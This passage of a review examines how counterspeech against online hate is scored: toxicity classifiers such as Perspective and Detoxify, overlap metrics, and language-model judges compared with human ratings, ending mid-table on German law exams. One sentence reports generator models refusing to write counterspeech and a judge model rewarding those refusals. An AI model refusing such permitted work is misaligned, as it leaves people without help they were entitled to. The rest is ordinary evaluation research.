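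Perspective also often misjudges slurs that members of a group have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compares its scores with judgements by members of the communities concerned. Some of the largest differences involved repeated slurs, quoted hate and a paraphrased song lyric. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems, four general language models and four built for moderation, on the same 300 posts. None agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on slurs reclaimed within Black communities. These errors matter most when scoring human replies, as Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no group identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs anyway.

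Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 85 English words), according to Hartmann and colleagues. An insult near the end of a long chatbot reply would therefore not affect the score.

### What happens when little toxicity is left

Developers often train or filter their systems for low toxicity, and CoARL's combined reward includes it. When toxic texts become rarer, a high toxicity score is more likely to be a false alarm, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 160 of them and 16 harmless texts, so 9 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only ten are toxic, it flags eight of them and about 20 harmless texts, so 71 per cent of its flags are wrong.

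Welbl and colleagues were early to test this directly. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and reduced its toxicity in three ways:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The strictest version kept only 22 per cent of the documents.
- They generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01.
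- They used PPLM, a method that steers a model away from toxic text as it writes.

With all three combined, the probability of toxicity on harmless prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.01. To check whether people saw the same improvement, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. They chose many continuations with high scores and corrected for this when calculating averages.

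The averages held up well. Versions with lower Perspective scores also had lower human toxicity ratings, with few exceptions. Agreement on individual texts was less stable, as these Spearman correlations with human ratings show:

| Version of the model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
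| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Output filter only | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Stronger detoxification doesn't always reduce agreement. Perspective's correlation fell to 0.17 when Welbl and colleagues used both filters, but returned to 0.49 when they added PPLM. Filtering with a classifier didn't always lower that classifier's agreement either. The output filter used the BERT classifier, whose correlation rose slightly when this was the only filter.

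The evidence is clearer for high Perspective scores. After strong detoxification, people judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless, although the version with all three methods had only three such texts. Mentions of identity were a common cause of this mismatch. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2 per cent of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged texts and judged 32 per cent harmless, 34 per cent toxic and the rest unclear.

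Perspective's scores also differed by dialect in a way that human ratings did not. When prompted with tweets, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human ratings of a sample averaged 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

Human ratings aren't a perfect standard here either. The raters had no instructions on whether to count a text as toxic if it quoted abuse to disagree with it or was rude to a hateful group such as Nazis. Both are common in counterspeech.

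Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that using the same classifier for both hides its errors, because the evaluation repeats the filter's mistakes. They also cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human labels of incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. But Perspective has outperformed academic hate-speech classifiers in realistic tests, so replacing it with one of them wouldn't necessarily help.

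### Scores from a hosted service

Jigsaw hosts Perspective and has sometimes retrained it without telling users, so the same text can get different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell by 46 per cent, from 21,744 in the published data, which was scored in 2020 or earlier, to 11,676 in February 2023.

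They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and as a result 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its share fell only from 0.107 to 0.090.

Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so a new system can look better than older ones just because its developers scored it later. Pozzobon and colleagues found an example in UDDIA, a detoxification method whose developers had compared it with results copied from an earlier paper. After rescoring, UDDIA's average highest score over 25 continuations fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, but the older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA's relative position got worse. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every system's texts together and reporting the date.

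Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective's service, after which nobody will be able to score new texts on the same scale. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and is not offering help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow some comparisons with old results.

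Detoxify avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy of the model. They still need to state which copy they used, since Unitary warns that the versions on Hugging Face give different results from those in its own software library.

### Classifiers and language models on the same texts

General language models can also judge toxicity. In the test by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective's toxicity score, but it still struggled with quotation. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies where it mistook a mention for a use, and 4.5 per cent of those where it recognised the mention. Explaining a distinction in the prompt doesn't always help. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

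The two kinds of scorer can disagree sharply about which system is less toxic. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied programs that rewrite abusive sentences politely. They measured toxicity with Perspective and a classifier of their own, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate from 1 to 5 how much offensive language each program had removed and how much of the meaning it had kept. These are some of the results:

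| Program | Classifier toxicity (lower is better) | Offensive language removed (higher) | Meaning kept (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 0.34 | 1.53 | 5.00 |
| DetoxLLM | 0.40 | 4.90 | 3.60 |
| AEGIS, no guidance | 0.84 | 4.37 | 1.87 |
| AEGIS, guidance on which words to change | 0.35 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| AEGIS, guidance and self-revision | 0.25 | 4.66 | 3.19 |

The classifier scored ParaDetox's output as less toxic than DetoxLLM's, but Gemini rated DetoxLLM far higher. Part of the reason may be that the classifier scores only the new sentence, while Gemini compares it with the original. ParaDetox's perfect score for meaning suggests that it changed very little, and a barely altered sentence can still get a fairly low toxicity score if the original was mild.

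That explanation doesn't fit AEGIS without guidance. Its rewrites got a very high toxicity score even though Gemini judged that most of the offensive language was gone, and they kept little of the original meaning. The model may have produced lectures about hate speech instead of rewrites, which would fill its outputs with the names of identity groups. Park and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the results don't show which scorer was wrong.

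## Language models prompted to act as judges

An LLM judge gets its task from a prompt, so Gemini needed no labelled examples to rate the rewrites in the AEGIS comparison. A judge's score depends on the prompt, the model and the method for turning the output into a number.

### From prompt to score

A typical prompt contains the hateful message, the reply, a criterion and a scale. In *CSEval*, for example, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ask the model to score aggressiveness from 1 to 5, which they define by abusive language, strength of disagreement, tone and personal attacks. CSEval is a dataset of expert-rated counterspeech from four of CoARL's developers.

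A model judge can score a text differently when asked to rate several qualities separately. Jones and colleagues had Vicuna-33B, an open model, rate a reply to an anti-immigrant message. The reply was a general appeal for respect and unity. Vicuna gave it 1 star out of 5 when asked for one overall score, while people gave it 4. When asked about separate aspects, Vicuna gave it 5 for opposition and 1 for specificity, which fits the reply quite well.

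The simplest way to get a score is to take the number the model writes. This produces many ties, because most texts get one of two or three values. Damo and colleagues try to prevent this by telling their judges to use the full scale and avoid defaulting to high scores. Another method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers:

score = Σ s × p(s)

A judge model's score for a reply can be calculated by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for one reply and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The model's most likely answer is 4 both times, but the weighted scores are 3.9 and 3.7. Researchers can only use this method if they have access to the probabilities.

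A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one or declare a tie. This avoids having to decide what a score of 3 means, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Nine systems form 36 pairs for every hateful message.

### Position, length and self-preference

In paired comparisons, the verdict can depend on which text comes first. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, showing every pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed their choice in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Allowing ties and having the judge assess each criterion first reduced the disagreement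 between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent.

According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), position effects occur mostly when the two texts being compared are similar in quality. They are therefore most likely to matter when researchers compare two good systems. Rating texts one at a time doesn't remove order effects entirely. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of items in a scoring rubric changed which text ranked first in 21 to 38 per cent of cases, even with the least biased judge tested.

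Length also affects judges' choices. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74 per cent of decided pairs, but 57 per cent when they held all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. In a test that ranked eight models on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured a self-preference of 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 places for Claude Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.65 places when measured by rank but slightly negative when measured by the scores the model gave, so the result depends on the measure as well as the judge.

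### Twelve open models against expert ratings

Johnny Alali, Nicolás Benjamín Ocampo and Davide Ceolin ran the most extensive of the tests on counterspeech in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. They used 1,400 human-written replies from CSEval, which experts had rated on four qualities:

- relevance, or how well the reply addresses the hateful message
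- coherence, or whether it counters the message with specific, logical arguments
- aggressiveness, where lower is better
- suitableness, or whether someone could post it without editing

Suitableness has a scale of 1 to 3, and the others run from 1 to 5. The judges were 12 open-weight models with 7 to 141 billion parameters. Each received three kinds of prompt: one with only a definition of the quality, one that added example ratings, and one that added a list of questions to consider. This gave 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality. These are the best results for each quality:

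| Quality | Highest weighted kappa | Highest Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Suitableness | 0.03 | 0.05 |

This kappa gives partial credit when scores are close but not equal. Only 38 of the 144 combinations exceeded the range expected from random scoring, and none of those were for suitableness. Mixtral 8×22B had the highest rank correlation, 0.43 for aggressiveness. Its kappa was only 0.07 because it gave the replies different scores from the experts, even though it ranked them in roughly the same order.

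Some of the results probably reflect a technical problem. Four models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations. A 1 is the best score for aggressiveness and the worst for the other three qualities, so these models can't have been assessing the replies. Alali and colleagues had the models output only a score, with no written reasoning, which may have contributed to the problem.

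The expert ratings are also unusual. About 95 per cent of the coherence scores are 1 or 2, and half of the replies got the lowest score for suitableness, although people wrote all of them. Such a narrow range makes a high correlation harder to reach. The low scores also raise doubts about the CoARL table, because 964 of these replies answer messages in CoARL's dataset, whose human replies serve as references. If the experts are right, similarity to those references is a poor sign of quality. But the ratings themselves need checking, because Hengle and colleagues print two human-written replies with average coherence scores of 4.0 and 5.0, whereas no reply in the set of 1,400 has a 5 for coherence.

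Alali and colleagues also had the models compare pairs of replies to the same message. They derived the correct answers from the expert scores, counting equal scores as a tie. The highest kappa was 0.25, for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. When they instead compared the scores this model had given each reply separately, kappa rose to 0.35. But across all the models, neither method was consistently better.

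The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but only 0.21 and 0.18 with the experts. Ties may explain part of this gap, since half of the correct answers for coherence were ties. A judge that never declared a tie but got every other pair right would reach a kappa of only about 0.34, while two such judges could agree with each other far more often. Ties can't explain the results for suitableness, where OLMo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was −0.01. The two models seem to judge suitableness by a similar standard, which differs from the experts'.

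### More favourable results

Jones and colleagues tested LLM judges on 180 replies written by DialoGPT, ChatGPT and Vicuna. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated the same replies. GPT-4's overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the crowdworkers' ratings, and the average of Vicuna's five aspect scores reached 0.77. The correlations were negative for BERTScore (−0.09) and for the overlap metrics ROUGE-L (−0.12) and BLEU-4 (−0.19).

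These figures combine replies from three generators of very different quality. DialoGPT's replies were often incoherent, so a judge can do well on the combined set just by recognising which replies are DialoGPT's. ChatGPT's replies received such uniform ratings that a separate correlation for them would mean little. The LLM judges' correlations were lower on Vicuna's replies alone. GPT-4 often underrated these replies, and Jones and colleagues suggest this may be because they differed from its own writing.

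For CSEval, Hengle and colleagues collected expert ratings of 7,926 replies from five systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also developed a way to calibrate the judge's instructions:

1. A language model drafts evaluation steps from a few rated examples.
2. The judge applies each draft to replies from a validation set of 500, and the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' are kept for the next round.
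3. The model revises weak drafts after seeing the three replies where its scores were furthest from the experts'.

These are the Spearman correlations with the expert ratings:

| Scorer | Relevance | Aggressiveness | Coherence | Suitableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| METEOR | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
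| Llama 3, calibrated | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Mistral, calibrated | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, definition only | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, calibrated | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Calibration clearly helped GPT-4. The open models were much weaker, and on coherence they did no better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore.

The published averages understate how well most of the similarity metrics perform. A negative correlation with aggressiveness is favourable for these metrics, because it means that replies closer to the reference are less aggressive. Hengle and colleagues average it with the positive correlations without reversing its sign, which gives ROUGE-L an average of 0.15. Reversing the sign raises this to 0.23, still far below calibrated GPT-4's 0.58.

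CSEval also tests the classifiers from the CoARL table. None of the reported correlations exceeds 0.07 for Pro-Con or 0.14 for the argument-quality model, so a good stance score is almost useless for predicting the qualities the experts rated. CSEval has no rating for stance, so these results don't measure how well Pro-Con detects opposition.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, tested whether a judge can rank whole systems. They compared eight generators and a set of human-written replies in a tournament, where a win earned one point and a tie half a point. Three people judged 720 comparisons based on 20 hateful messages, and JudgeLM, an open model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, judged the same ones. The reported Spearman correlation with the human ranking is 0.88 for JudgeLM and 0.50 for BERTScore,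 the best conventional metric.

The correlation of 0.88 appears to be a mistake. The published table lists the human-written replies third in JudgeLM's ranking, but their score of 8.98 is the sixth highest. Correcting this lowers the correlation to 0.70, which is still higher than BERTScore's. However, with nine systems, the confidence interval runs from near zero to above 0.9.

People ranked the human-written replies second, but JudgeLM gave them about half as many points as people did. It ranked Llama 2 Chat fourth by score, while people ranked it eighth. Zubiaga and colleagues found that JudgeLM favoured long, detailed replies, couldn't tell whether their facts were true, and rewarded answers in which a model refused to write counterspeech.

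### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears when the same statistic and similar models are compared. The low figures from Alali and colleagues are mainly kappas, while the favourable studies report correlations. On coherence, the best open model in Alali and colleagues' study reached a rank correlation of 0.42, slightly above the 0.33 to 0.35 of CSEval's calibrated open models. The 0.60 in CSEval came from GPT-4, which Alali and colleagues didn't test because they excluded closed models.

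The studies also differ in what they evaluated. Zubiaga and colleagues ranked systems, so errors on individual replies could cancel out. Jones and colleagues and CSEval rated individual replies but pooled several generators, which lets differences between systems raise the correlation. Alali and colleagues used only human-written replies, so their correlation could not rise in this way. The human raters ranged from crowdworkers to experts, which alone can change the result.

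The results for suitableness are harder to reconcile. Even the open models in CSEval reached 0.28 and 0.36, while nothing in the later study exceeded 0.05. Generated replies may include more obviously unusable ones, such as incoherent or abusive replies. CSEval's experts also disagreed most about suitableness, and in the final round each expert rated a separate set, so many replies have only one person's rating.

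CSEval also reports how well its judges ranked replies by overall quality. All six set-ups scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. Random rankings can also score high on NDCG. If five replies are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a random order scores 0.86 on average. Without a random baseline, the reported scores are weak evidence that the judges ranked well.

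### Would newer models do better?

None of these counterspeech studies includes a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from general tests. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers, while JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong. These are some of the kappas:

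| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |

The newer models are far better at recognising correct answers but only slightly better at predicting human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Alali and colleagues tested, scores marginally higher than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench. Disagreement between people limits how high any judge can score on that benchmark. Counterspeech quality is also mostly a matter of preference, so a frontier judge may be only modestly better, except perhaps at spotting false claims.

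Order effects also persist in some newer models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 55.6 per cent of pairs in one dataset. But Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often overall.

### What agreement among judges adds

Researchers often use several LLM judges so that one model's quirks matter less. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 natural language inference items, each labelled by 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth can be estimated with this formula:

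effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge.

Unanimous verdicts from the nine judges were still informative, and were right 90.9 per cent of the time. But if the judges' errors had been independent, such verdicts would almost never have been wrong. People disagreed on many of the items, so the judges may share fewer errors on clearer tasks.

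Agreement between LLM judges can show that a result doesn't depend on the choice of one model, but not that the result is right. Damo and colleagues use three small models as judges. Two of them also wrote replies in the experiments, so the researchers added a third that hadn't, and they report good agreement among all three. This makes simple self-preference less likely, but all three could still prefer long replies or a particular tone. One of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models that gave every reply the same score in a test by Alali and colleagues, although that test used a different prompt.

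Adding another model to check the judges has the same weakness. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews such methods and lists shared biases among the unsolved problems. Disagreement among the judges may be more useful in practice. Alali and colleagues suggest using it to choose which replies people should examine, though people also need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts to catch shared errors.

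## Measured agreement and divergence across the kinds of scorer

When several kinds of scorer rate the same systems, their scores can be correlated with one another and with human preferences. The CoARL table is a good place to start because it has two kinds of similarity metric and three classifiers. A few newer studies add LLM judges and larger panels of people.

### The CoARL columns against one another

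The Spearman correlations below are new calculations from the twelve rows published by Hengle and colleagues, who don't report correlations between their columns. The calculations treat higher as better for every measure, so "stance" means opposing the hateful message and "low toxicity" means a low Detoxify score.

| | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Quality | Low toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
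| METEOR | 0.70 | | | | |
| BERTScore | 0.84 | 0.49 | | | |
| Quality | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.60 | | |
| Low toxicity | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.85 | |
| Stance | −0.14 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.64 |

A scorer's type is a poor guide to which others it agrees with. METEOR and ROUGE-L are both overlap metrics, but METEOR agrees more closely with the quality and toxicity classifiers, which don't use the reference, than with ROUGE-L. The stance and quality classifiers are both from Project Debater, yet they tend to rank the systems in opposite orders.

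Four of the twelve rows are FLAN-T5 variants and four are GPT models. Leaving out one family at a time shows how much each affects the correlations.

| Pair of scorers | All twelve systems | Without FLAN-T5 variants | Without GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L and quality | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE-L and low toxicity | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| METEOR and quality | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Quality and low toxicity | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
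| Stance and ROUGE-L | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Stance and quality | −0.40 | −0.21 | 0.40 |
| Stance and low toxicity | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.07 |

Most of the correlation between ROUGE-L and quality comes from the FLAN-T5 variants, which score badly on both. The correlation drops to 0.24 without them. If the GPT models are removed instead, it rises to 0.98, so the two scorers agree almost completely about the other eight systems and differ mainly in where they rank the GPT models. Few-shot GPT-3.5, for example, ranks first on quality and fifth on ROUGE-L, as one would expect of a model that writes fluent arguments in words the annotators didn't use.

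The conflict between stance and low toxicity remains without the FLAN-T5 variants but disappears without the GPT models, and stance then also correlates positively with ROUGE-L and quality. So the apparent trade-off between opposing hate speech and replying politely comes mainly from the GPT rows. GPT-4's stance scores are doubtful because the classifier may have mistaken restated claims or courteous wording for support. If those scores are wrong, the table contains little evidence of a trade-off.

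None of these figures is precise. With twelve unrelated systems, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and with eight it must be beyond ±0.74. The correlation of −0.64 between stance and low toxicity barely meets that threshold, and the −0.60 with eight systems doesn't. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the systems are related. The table contains only averages, so it can't show whether the scorers agree about individual replies.

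### The CoARL columns against human preferences

Hengle and colleagues had their 35 evaluators rank replies from CoARL and three other systems on five criteria. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that CoARL won.

| CoARL against | Makes sense on its own | Grammar and fluency | Contextual relevance | Argumentative effectiveness | Matches requested type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, few-shot | 57 | 32 | 39 | 46 | 61 |
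| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 60 | 31 | 55 | 38 | 68 |
| DialoGPT | 62 | 47 | 73 | 58 | 66 |

METEOR, BERTScore, low toxicity and argument quality all correctly predict how CoARL compares with each of its three rivals on argumentative effectiveness. ROUGE-L and stance rank CoARL above all three, so they correctly predict only its win over DialoGPT. BERTScore's success is partly luck, because it gives CoARL 0.876 and DialoGPT 0.875.

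Agreement between the scorers and people varies by criterion. People preferred CoARL to all three rivals on making sense without context and on matching the requested type of reply. For those criteria, ROUGE-L and stance predict every result, while METEOR and argument quality predict only one. On grammar and fluency, people preferred all three rivals to CoARL. No scorer in the table predicts this, because they all rank CoARL above DialoGPT.

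Three comparisons are too few to validate a scorer, because random guessing would get the direction of all three right one time in eight. All three involve CoARL, so anything unusual about its replies affects every result. It would take about 600 independent comparisons to distinguish the narrowest result on effectiveness, 46 per cent against GPT-4, from an even split. None of the five criteria covers whether a reply opposes the hateful message, so the stance column is untested.

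### Seven systems and 4,800 raters

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with a far larger panel. They built 36 versions of a counterspeech generator from LLaMA2-13B, a 2023 language model, and had each version answer 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Some versions also received earlier messages from the thread or the user's comment history, and some were further trained on human replies or Reddit conversations.

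Seven automatic indicators scored the replies:

- relevance, measured as ROUGE between the reply and the toxic comment
- diversity, or how little a version's replies resemble one another
- readability, based on the length of words and sentences
- toxicity, from Perspective API
- adaptation, or how much the replies differ from those of the unmodified model
- two measures of similarity to the user's own writing, one for vocabulary and one for style

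Cima and colleagues combined the seven rankings into the single order that had the smallest total disagreement with them. They then had people rate replies from the unmodified model and six other versions, including the highest- and lowest-ranked of each type. One group of 2,444 people saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the community's name, the previous message and a summary of the user. Both groups rated relevance, adequacy, truthfulness, persuasiveness and how artificial the reply seemed.

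The combined automatic ranking had a Kendall's τ of −0.05 with the first human group's ranking and −0.43 with the second's. When BERTScore replaced ROUGE in the indicators, τ with the second group's ranking was −0.71. The τ between the two human rankings was 0.62.

Of the 21 pairs that seven systems form, the automatic ranking agreed with the first group on 10 and with the second on 6, and the BERTScore version agreed with the second on 3. The two groups agreed with each other on 17. A random ranking would reach a τ at least as far from zero as −0.43 about 24 per cent of the time. For −0.71 the figure is 3 per cent, but this was one of six comparisons between automatic and human rankings.

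Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) had already published the ratings and the correlations of −0.05 and −0.43 in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, so the two papers count as one test of automatic scores against human ratings.

The published scores for the seven versions help explain the mismatch:

| Version | Diversity (higher is better) | Readability (higher) | Toxicity (lower) | Style similarity (higher) | No moderating address | Average tokens |
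|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.562 | 0.576 | 0.050 | 0.519 | 0% | 56 |
| With thread | 0.566 | 0.574 | 0.040 | 0.524 | 0% | 59 |
| With thread and user history | 0.618 | 0.538 | 0.063 | 0.535 | 0% | 74 |
| Trained on counterspeech and Reddit | 0.794 | 0.906 | 0.176 | 0.503 | 81% | 19 |
| Trained on Reddit interventions, with history | 0.768 | 0.872 | 0.172 | 0.478 | 36% | 12 |
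| Trained on counterspeech and interventions, with history | 0.815 | 0.892 | 0.127 | 0.498 | 66% | 14 |
| Trained on counterspeech and Reddit, with thread and history | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.144 | 0.517 | 91% | 17 |

People generally preferred the three versions without further training. They found the four trained versions less artificial but rated them lower than the unmodified model on nearly everything else. The trained versions score better on diversity and readability because their replies are short and varied, and on adaptation because any departure from the unmodified model improves that score.

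By contrast, toxicity and style similarity both rank all three untrained versions above all four trained ones, as people did. A combined ranking can hide this agreement, since the toxicity classifier is only one of seven indicators. The study is therefore evidence against this combination, but not against every score in it. The seven versions also fall into two groups, so any measure that happens to separate the groups will correlate strongly with the human ratings, either positively or negatively.

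None of the indicators compares a reply with a human-written reference. The negative correlations say nothing about ROUGE or BERTScore in their usual role.

The last version in the table shows how badly such indicators can mislead. It ranked highest among the versions that combined information about the conversation and the user, but 91 per cent of its replies contained no moderating address, meaning no request directed at the commenter, no appeal to a norm of behaviour and no opening instruction. One reply, "I think it's more about the color than anything else," is fluent and harmless but counters nothing. The main cause seems to have been training on replies that rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it. The extra input wasn't the cause, because the untrained model received the same thread and history and never failed in this way.

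A purely factual rebuttal would also count as having no moderating address, so not all of the 91 per cent are failures. Raters tended to find such replies less adequate, however. Cima and colleagues suggest that people were rewarding replies that sounded like a moderator, and a panel that dislikes being moderated might have ranked the systems differently.

Individual raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.002 and 0.008 depending on the question, and two people gave the same reply the same score only 29 per cent of the time. The averages are steadier because each version received more than 4,700 ratings in each group, and the two groups' rankings were fairly similar. But with ratings this noisy, the study provides little evidence about whether a scorer picks the better of two individual replies.

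The raters also saw a sample without the systems' extreme replies, because Cima and colleagues chose the 20 replies closest to each version's average scores. None of the 140 selected replies had a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 3 to 13 per cent of all replies from the trained versions.

### Counterspeech with retrieved facts

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) compares reference-based metrics with human ratings. Four language models answered 5,003 hateful messages, first unaided and then with summaries of documents from the United Nations and the European Union. JudgeLM compared the two sets of replies. For ten of the messages, 26 volunteers also said whether each reply was effective, giving 260 votes per system.

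These are the results for the best of three retrieval methods. Arrows run from the unaided replies to those with retrieved facts.

| Model | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | JudgeLM preferred retrieval | Votes for "effective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.116 → 0.112 | 0.164 → 0.174 | 0.858 → 0.851 | 71% | 171 → 197 |
| Command-R 7B | 0.116 → 0.114 | 0.143 → 0.160 | 0.859 → 0.852 | 62% | 120 → 172 |
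| Mistral 7B | 0.112 → 0.106 | 0.144 → 0.151 | 0.858 → 0.854 | 71% | 109 → 156 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.149 → 0.166 | 0.858 → 0.854 | 84% | 148 → 191 |

The pattern is almost the same for the other two retrieval methods. In all twelve combinations of model and method, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell with retrieval while METEOR rose. JudgeLM preferred retrieval in eleven of the twelve. A safety classifier from OpenAI gave slightly lower scores to the replies with retrieval every time. The overlap metrics therefore disagreed with each other, and METEOR favored retrieval, as the LLM judge and the volunteers did.

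Across the eight systems in the table, the Spearman correlation with the volunteers' votes is 0.95 for METEOR, −0.26 for ROUGE-L, −0.77 for BERTScore and −0.88 for BLEU. These figures are less decisive than they look, because the eight systems are really four pairs and the votes cover only ten messages, while the metrics cover all 5,003.

The references are probably part of the explanation. They were the dataset's own replies, which people and a language model had produced together, and the volunteers rated them worst of all. A metric that rewards closeness to the references therefore gave higher scores to replies that resembled them. The references received 48 votes for effectiveness, while the weakest generated set received 109.

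Length may explain why METEOR behaved differently, because its heavy weight on recall favours longer replies. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, unaided replies averaged 35 tokens. The paper gives two conflicting averages for the standard retrieval set-up, 54 and 89, but both are well above 35. JudgeLM's prompt instructed it to prefer replies with more relevant facts, which also favours retrieval.

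As in earlier tests with other panels, the identity of the raters affected the scores. Volunteers who belonged to a targeted group judged 43 per cent of the unaided replies effective, compared with 53 per cent for the other volunteers. For replies generated with retrieval, the figures were 68 and 71 per cent. Both groups preferred retrieval, so the metrics disagree with both groups here.

Agreement on individual replies was much weaker. None of the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings of single replies remained statistically significant after Damo and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. With only 90 replies, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

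### Legal answers and statistics answers

Overlap metrics did much better in German law. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had twelve language models write solutions to law exam cases. GPT-5.4-mini graded the solutions with a detailed marking scheme. One set of 15 new cases gives these correlations between the metrics and the judge:

| Metric | Individual solutions (Pearson) | System averages (Spearman) |
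|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.88 |
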